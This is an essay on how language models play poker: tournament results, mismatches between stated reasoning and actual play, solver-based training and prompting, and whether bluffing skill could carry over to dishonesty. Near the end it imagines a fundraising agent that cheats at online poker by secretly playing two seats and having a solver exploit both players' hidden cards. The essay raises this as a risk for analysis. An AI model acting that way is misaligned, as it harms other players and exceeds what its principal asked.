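The ten models played very differently despite having the same instructions. Grok 4 reraised more than half the time, nine times as often as Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Aggression alone doesn't explain the results. When acting first, GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands and lost by far the most, while GPT-5.2 raised with 92% and won the most. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that play after the flop accounts for much of the difference.

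These scores depend heavily on who else was at the table. GPT-5 mini accounts for about two thirds of all the money lost, and its losses raised the other models' results by an average of 10.5 bb/100 each. Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but came third overall because its wins were large.

Grok 4 did much worse against a strong opponent than against other language models. In GTO Wizard's test, it lost 60 bb/100, about as much as a program that always folds, while Gemini 3 Pro lost 30. Against other language models, Grok 4 won 27 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost 15. The two tests used different stacks and prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, wild aggression plausibly wins money from opponents who fold too much and loses it to a program that doesn't.

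Game Arena gave the models far more information about each other than Libratus used about its opponents. It divided play into episodes of 100 hands, and within an episode a model could read the full record of earlier hands, including the opponent's private cards even when a hand had ended in a fold. Game Arena prompted each model to start from equilibrium play and depart from it to exploit the opponent's habits. The full record should make opponent modelling much easier than it was for the professionals who faced Libratus.

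But the published results don't show whether the models adapted. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report average win rates and styles but don't compare the start of an episode with the end. A model that had learned something about its opponent should win more in the last 20 hands than in the first 20, or more with the record than without it. Grok 4's large wins against weak opponents could come from adaptation or from a fixed aggressive style.

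### Stated reasoning and actual play

Because language models explain their decisions in words, researchers can check whether the explanation matches the action. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a mismatch the "knowing-doing gap". In one hand of limit hold'em, the small model Qwen2.5-3B held a three and a ten. It correctly reasoned that the hand was weak and that it should fold, but then raised.

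Another language model graded 20 explanations from each model for consistency between reasoning and action, on a scale from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, a six-card game also used to study abstraction, Qwen2.5-3B scored 1.53, fairly close to the 1.85 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini. The smaller model did worse on factual accuracy, scoring only 0.18. Stronger models also made factual errors. GPT-4o treated a king and a ten of different suits as a hand to fold, though the hand had about 60% equity.

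Dai and colleagues then tried to correct these faults in Qwen2.5-7B through training. They first had the model imitate about 5,000 examples, with actions from a CFR+ solver and explanations written by a language model in the style of a professional. Next, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding each action based on its regret according to a solver. Regret is the central quantity in counterfactual regret minimization, but here it is used to train a model that still has to choose its own actions during play.

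The training did more to make the model's reasoning sound professional than to make it accurate. In Leduc hold'em, its score for using game-theoretic principles instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.93, while its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. Over 100 games against CFR+, its losses fell from 68.5 chips to 34.

When Dai and colleagues replaced the regret rewards with self-play and a reward only for the final result, the model lost 103.5 chips to CFR+, more than it had lost before any training. The same approach had improved its play in the simpler Kuhn poker. A reward at the end of a hand gives a language model little information about which decision was wrong, whereas CFR calculates regrets separately for each decision.

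### Expert rules in the prompt

A cheaper approach leaves the model unchanged and gives it better information. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, claim that this lets language models play at an expert level "without training or solvers". At each decision, their software does the following:

1. It describes the situation with labels, such as how strong the hand is and whether the shared cards make a flush likely.
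2. It selects the advice that fits these labels from a library written by experienced poker players.
3. It works out which actions are reasonable, using a budget for how much betting each kind of hand can support. A pair that uses the highest shared card can typically bet in two rounds, for example, and larger bets use up more of the budget.
4. It asks the language model to choose among the remaining actions, and checks that the choice is legal.

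The software therefore reads the cards for the model and rules out many bad moves. Li, Wang and Huang tested it against GTO Wizard AI in April and May 2026, with at least 5,000 hands per version. The table gives results in bb/100.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
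| The rules with no language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The improvement for GPT-5.5 is large, but the last row shows that a program with no language model, which always takes the first action on the list of reasonable ones, does as well as GPT-5.5 on its own. GPT-5.5 clearly adds something to the rules, since the two together beat the rules alone by 7.5 bb/100, more than twice the standard error. The two Claude models' leads over the rules alone could be luck.

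The program works "without solvers" only during play. The library includes tables of how often to raise, call or fold with each hand before the flop. Its writers had spent years studying equilibrium strategy, and through them the program received much of what a solver would calculate.

The evidence for "expert-level" is also weak. Li and colleagues rely mainly on Slumbot, which had lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. Measured by losses to GTO Wizard AI, GPT-5.3 with an ordinary prompt was already doing better than Slumbot, though programs that do well against one opponent may still lose to each other. A loss of 5.7 bb/100 is a good result against a near-equilibrium program, but nobody tested how badly a determined professional could exploit the player that lost.

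Wang and colleagues instead derived the rules from a solver. They collected its solutions to more than 250 million decisions, compressed them into a decision tree, and turned parts of the tree into short written rules for the prompt. Language models then estimated how often to take each action with hands whose solutions they hadn't seen. Across eight setups, the average distance between the models' probabilities and the solver's fell from 0.211 to 0.100. The models' most likely action matched the solver's 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%.

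This addresses the weakness in mixing more directly than PokerSkill does, because it scores the whole set of probabilities. But the model still depends on the solver, which analyses the position to pick a relevant rule. The result shows that models can follow good advice about how often to bet, but it is much weaker evidence that they could work out the frequencies themselves.

### Whether poker skill spreads

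Unlike Libratus, a language model uses the same network for every task, so both its skill at poker and any habit of bluffing could in principle carry over to other tasks.

Game Arena provides some indirect evidence that a model that wins at poker, bluffs included, isn't necessarily good at lying to other players in conversation. Mostly the same models played its poker, chess and Werewolf games. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first in chess and Werewolf but eighth of ten in poker, while GPT-5.2 came first in poker and fourth in chess. The correlation between the poker and chess rankings is only about 0.16 for the ten models that played both, where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relationship. For poker and Werewolf, it is about 0.21, based on eight models.

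Because these comparisons are between finished models, they can't show what poker training does. A direct test would train one copy of a model on Kuhn poker and another on a game with no hidden information, then compare how honestly the two describe, for example, their own mistakes in a programming task. The experiments by Dai and colleagues don't settle this, because they scored their trained models only on poker and on explanations of poker decisions.

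The outcome of such a test isn't obvious. Training that rewards betting on a worthless hand changes the same network that answers people's questions, which is a reason to worry. But a bet has no accepted meaning, so a model can learn to bluff without ever writing a false sentence. If the model explains its reasoning privately before it bets, an accurate explanation would even help it play well. Werewolf seems riskier to train on, because a player who is secretly a werewolf usually has to lie in words.

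### When a general agent calls a solver

A language model can rely on a poker program instead of its own skill at the game. Dai and colleagues built ToolPoker, in which a language model sends a description of the position to a solver. The solver returns an action, the hand's equity and the likely ranges, which the model uses to choose and explain its move. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this first by imitation, then by rewarding it for calling the solver properly and choosing the solver's action.

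The model had lost 68.5 chips to CFR+ in Leduc hold'em and 101 to a neural version of CFR in limit hold'em. With the solver, it lost 3 and 5. Each match lasted 100 games, and a single game of limit hold'em could be worth up to 99 chips, so these smaller losses are effectively ties, as one would expect when a solver chooses the moves on both sides. The model's contribution was to call the solver correctly and explain the answer, and Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to occasional errors in those calls.

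General-purpose language models can also write specialized poker programs, as Brown and Sandholm did when they wrote Libratus. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models program poker bots over five rounds of revision, then entered the bots in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's bot came first.

In either arrangement, the solver or bot stays as narrow as before. But people chose the game, the legal actions and the payoffs for Libratus, while a general agent could choose all three itself.

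Although a solver can plan only narrowly, this doesn't limit what an agent can use it for. Suppose somebody asks an agent to raise money for a club, and it decides to play online poker. It might use the solver for a tournament, with prize money as the payoff, and later for a cash game, with chips as the payoff. It might also consider playing two seats at the same table under different names. If it describes a game in which one player sees both sets of private cards, the solver will compute a strategy for that too. The solver can't detect the cheating because it uses whatever rules the agent gives it.

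A language model's objective is also harder to determine than that of Libratus, whose payoffs are numbers in its code. In Game Arena, the objective is a sentence in the prompt. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explicitly told the models to maximize expected winnings, because otherwise a model might reasonably play cautiously to protect its money, or play to entertain. A model's goal therefore depends partly on how it interprets its instructions, which nobody can check by reading a published algorithm.

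None of these experiments gave a model the freedom that the fundraising agent has. Dai and colleagues chose the games and rewarded models for agreeing with the solver. The models that wrote bots could decide how the bots played, but not what counted as winning.
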